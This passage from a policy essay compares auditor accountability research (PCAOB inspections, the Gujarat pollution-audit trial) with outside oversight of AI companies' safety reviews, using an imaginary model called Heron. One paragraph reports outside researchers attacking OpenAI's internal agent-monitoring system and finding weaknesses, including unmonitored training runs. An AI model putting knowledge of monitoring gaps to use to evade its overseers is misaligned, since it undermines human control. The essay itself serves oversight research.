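Many psychologists concluded from such experiments that people should answer for how they reached a judgment rather than for its outcome. But Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) pointed out in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that the experimenters usually hadn't told participants what a good process looked like, so participants had to think broadly to be safe. Employees of a real organisation usually know which procedures their managers approve of and can protect themselves by following even poor ones.

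Reviewers at the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, might run the standard test, fill in every section of the template and never ask whether the test was any good. An outside reader who checked only whether they had followed the procedure would encourage this.

In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues ran a ten-month study in which 1,850 volunteers forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. They randomly assigned the volunteers to answer for their accuracy (outcome), their reasoning (process) or both. They scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2, with 0.5 for someone who always answers 50% to a yes-or-no question.

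The averaged forecasts of people judged on accuracy scored 0.28, compared with 0.33 for those judged on reasoning and 0.30 for those judged on both (lower is better). But forecasters judged on reasoning wrote explanations that were more useful to other people. A separate group who answered to nobody did worse, scoring 0.41, which suggests that any accountability is better than none. That comparison is weaker because, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge, the groups were not well matched.

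No one can wait for catastrophes to find out whether an AI company's safety reviewers are accurate, but the reviewers could make predictions that can be checked within months. Heron's reviewers might estimate what its successor will score on the troubleshooting test, or how likely outsiders are to get around its filters by June. An outside reader who kept the estimates could compare them with what happened.

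Research on working professionals is less encouraging. *Do the Right Thing* put advertising agency staff through a simulated meeting about an advertisement, and found that accountability could lead them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. But the broader record is better than Tetlock's remark suggests. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a review of 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016, found that accountability had many desirable effects on people's decisions and behaviour, though it cautioned that the results don't always carry over to public administration.

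### What auditors do when an inspector can check them

Company auditors are a closer comparison than students or forecasters because, like a developer's safety staff, they judge an organisation that pays them. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), has inspected the auditors of companies listed in the United States. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), the PCAOB must inspect firms with at least 100 such clients every year and those with fewer at least every three years. It must also publish a report on each inspection.

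The law covers foreign auditors too, but some governments have kept the inspectors out. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, used this to compare auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with auditors whom it couldn't. The first group did better on three measures:

- They more often warned that a client might not survive, in what accountants call a going-concern opinion.
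- They reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls.
- Their clients showed less sign of adjusting the accounts to make profits look better.

Lamoreaux found no observable difference between the two groups before inspections began. This makes it less likely that the auditors open to inspection had been better all along. But governments did not block the inspectors at random, so something else may have changed in those countries at the same time.

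The first measure is doubtful. In *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, Aobdia used the PCAOB's inspection data and found that audits with going-concern opinions were more likely to have deficiencies. Some auditors may issue the warning to protect themselves if the client fails. An AI company could do the same by writing that it "cannot rule out" each danger it reviews. More warnings after outsiders start reading would therefore be weak evidence of better judgment.

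Lamoreaux's result mostly reflects the effect of the outside reader rather than pay, because inspection did not change who hired or paid the auditors. Selection could still explain part of it, for instance if companies with something to hide preferred auditors whom American inspectors could not examine. The study also compares auditors who could be inspected with those who could not, whether or not an inspection had taken place. *Blind Spots*, an earlier version of the study, calls inspectors' access "akin to the threat of inspection".

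Actual inspections seem to improve audits. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies in 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but whose auditors were subject to PCAOB inspection. These companies' audits improved after the auditor's first inspection, by more than the threat of inspection alone could explain. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017) suggests that audits improve because inspectors find deficiencies and auditors then fix them. The same paper notes that auditors have a reason to resist, because stricter audits cost more and produce more bad news, and clients may dismiss an auditor for either.

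The benefits also depend on the inspector staying independent. CLS Blue Sky Blog reported in September 2026 that there was reason to suspect pressure on the PCAOB to overlook problems at the largest audit firms.

### Re-checking pollution readings in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and send the results to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues had independent engineers repeat some of the measurements for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The auditors had reported 7% of factories above the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

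These auditors already had an outside reader, the regulator, which received every report. It could strike off auditors who lied, and it could close factories or cut off their electricity. But it rarely checked the readings, and it considered the reports too unreliable to use.

For two years, the researchers tried a different system at about half of the 473 factories in the study, which they chose at random. They made four changes:

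- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, so the factory couldn't shop for a lenient one.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit in the first year. Other factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, less than it cost to take the measurements properly.
- They sent engineers, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
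- In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. The factories then reduced their pollution, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties.

Duflo and colleagues made the changes as a package, so they can't say for certain how much each one contributed. They can largely rule out selection, since some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one. The same comparison also suggests that extra income alone didn't make the firms honest.

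Paying auditors for accuracy probably helped. Reported pollution jumped at the new system's factories when the bonuses began, but this compares results over time, not between randomised groups. The effect of the re-checks is harder to isolate. Auditors reported higher readings from the first year, before the bonuses, but by then the researchers had also changed the fee and the way factories got their auditors. Late in the study, the researchers re-checked some factories under the old system without warning. Auditors who had recently had such a visit became more accurate at the old system's factories, although their pay had not changed. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

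The bonuses also depended on the re-checks, because rewarding accuracy requires measuring it. A checker doesn't need to repeat every reading. If each reading has a 20% chance of being re-checked, an auditor who fakes ten of them has only about an 11% chance that none of the ten will be re-checked.

AI companies have allowed a few tests of this kind. Two researchers, from METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. In October 2026, METR reported that the researchers had found several new weaknesses. When the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, but it has since said that it monitors all of them. Someone who read only OpenAI's account of its monitoring might have missed such gaps. However, OpenAI had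 agreed to this test, whereas the factories in Gujarat did not know when the engineers would come.

### How disclosure can backfire

*Over-Accountability* (Stephenson and Gersen, 2023) argues that making officials answer for their decisions sometimes worsens the problem it was meant to solve. This could happen at an AI company in at least four ways.

Having to disclose results might lead a company to avoid looking for risks. If Heron's developer suspects that a harder test would produce an alarming score that it would have to report, the easiest solution is not to run the test. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies underestimate their models' abilities because they don't fully draw them out. Rushed testing would lead to the same underestimates as deliberate avoidance, so this doesn't show that disclosure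 was the cause.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, recommends that developers test a model for dangerous abilities before staff use it widely, and that they try to forecast the abilities of future models. Setting a fixed time for testing makes it easier to detect when a developer skips it, because an outsider who learns that 300 engineers are using Heron can ask for the results.

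A second danger is that companies write to satisfy their lawyers. A reviewer's note that "the monitor missed one in ten dangerous requests" might become a statement that the company "continues to improve its monitoring", which is true but useless. The LessWrong critique gives a real example of vagueness, though lawyers may not have caused it. OpenAI once wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, without explaining how it had decided this or what result would change its mind.

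Companies can reduce this problem by committing in advance to what would change their conclusion, as the EU's Code of Practice partly requires. It also helps to ask for data, because a lawyer can soften wording more easily than a test score. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that experts want benchmark results, survey data, forecasts and the results of attempts to make models misbehave.

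Staff may also stop writing their doubts down. Heron's two dissenting reviewers recorded their objection in an 80-page document. If their manager expected that document to go to a regulator or come out in a lawsuit, the manager might suggest discussing the objection in person instead. The final document would look more confident, and the trustees or directors who relied on it would know less. There is no good public evidence of how often this happens at AI companies, since unrecorded doubts are hard to find. Interviews with staff help uncover them, and a rule that every review must record who disagreed and why helps get them written down.

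Finally, companies can send too much, as drug companies have done to the FDA. Asking for fewer documents would only partly solve this, because a company might then leave out the important ones. It would be better for the company to identify the few results that matter most to its conclusion and let the recipient ask for the rest.

In its January 2025 note, METR accepts that developers need not share everything, because openness can conflict with security. But it wants them to give assurances about the models they use only internally as well as those they sell. An outside reader bound by confidentiality can give the public some of that assurance without revealing the details, if they can check the company's claims.

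### The channels compared

The table applies these conditions to the main recipients. "Law" marks entries based on a statute, a company's charter or an agreement with a state. "Promise" marks entries based on a company policy, a voluntary code or a contract the company can decline to renew. "No (law)" means the law gives the recipient no such power, and "unknown" means no public rule or statement settles the matter.

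| Recipient | Told before or after the decision? | Sees evidence or only the finding? | Can check? | Can publish? | Can act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Before a release (law) | Its chair sees what the company's board sees (law) | Unknown | Unknown | Can halt a release (law) |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Usually after (promise) | Both (promise) | Can request an outside review (promise) | Unknown | Chooses most directors (law); veto in one situation (promise) |
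| METR's team inside Anthropic | Unknown | Both (promise) | Yes (promise) | Yes, with some redactions (promise) | No (promise) |
| US and British testing institutes | Before a release (promise) | Own test results (promise); company's finding unknown | Can test the model (promise) | Unknown | No (promise) |
| Cal OES | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule (law) | Summary of the finding (law) | No express power (law) | No (law) | No, but the attorney general can sue (law) |
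| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | After (law) | Both (law) | Only compliance (law) | The developer publishes a redacted report (law) | No, but the attorney general can sue (law) |
| EU AI Office | By the day of release (promise) | Both (promise) | Yes (law) | Not trade secrets (law) | Can restrict or recall a model, or seek a fine (law) |

Like Gujarat's regulator before the experiment, Cal OES relies on compulsory reports that nobody has to re-check. The experiment suggests that such reports may be badly wrong. But Gujarat's auditors had an unusually strong reason to lie, because a proper audit cost more than factories would pay, so the share of false readings there can't be used to estimate the share in California.

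The AI Office is the only recipient in the table with legal powers both to check and to act. But only companies that follow the voluntary Code automatically send it their full argument that a model is safe.

METR's team can check and publish more than most of the others, but its ability to do so depends entirely on promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that early company policies expressed an intention to "explore" oversight by boards or third parties. Giving six outsiders laptops goes much further than that, but companies can also become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores AI developers out of 100, reported that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, though new questions and newly included companies may explain part of the fall. Developers still tended to publish evaluations of their models' risks, but these had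 little outside involvement and would be hard for others to reproduce.

The table leaves out whether a company knows its reader's views, because no law or policy covers this. Anthropic knows METR's views well, since METR publishes them and has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's work. In the experiments, people who knew their audience's views tended to move towards them. With METR as the reader, this might make Anthropic's reports more cautious, which is fine, but it would not help Anthropic notice a danger that METR had also overlooked.

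Gujarat's solution was to have someone other than the factory choose the auditor. Anthropic could ask the Trust to pick each report's reviewer at random from several qualified organisations, and tell staff which one was picked only after they had finished their draft. That would be difficult now, because few organisations have the expertise, and those that do specialise in different risks.
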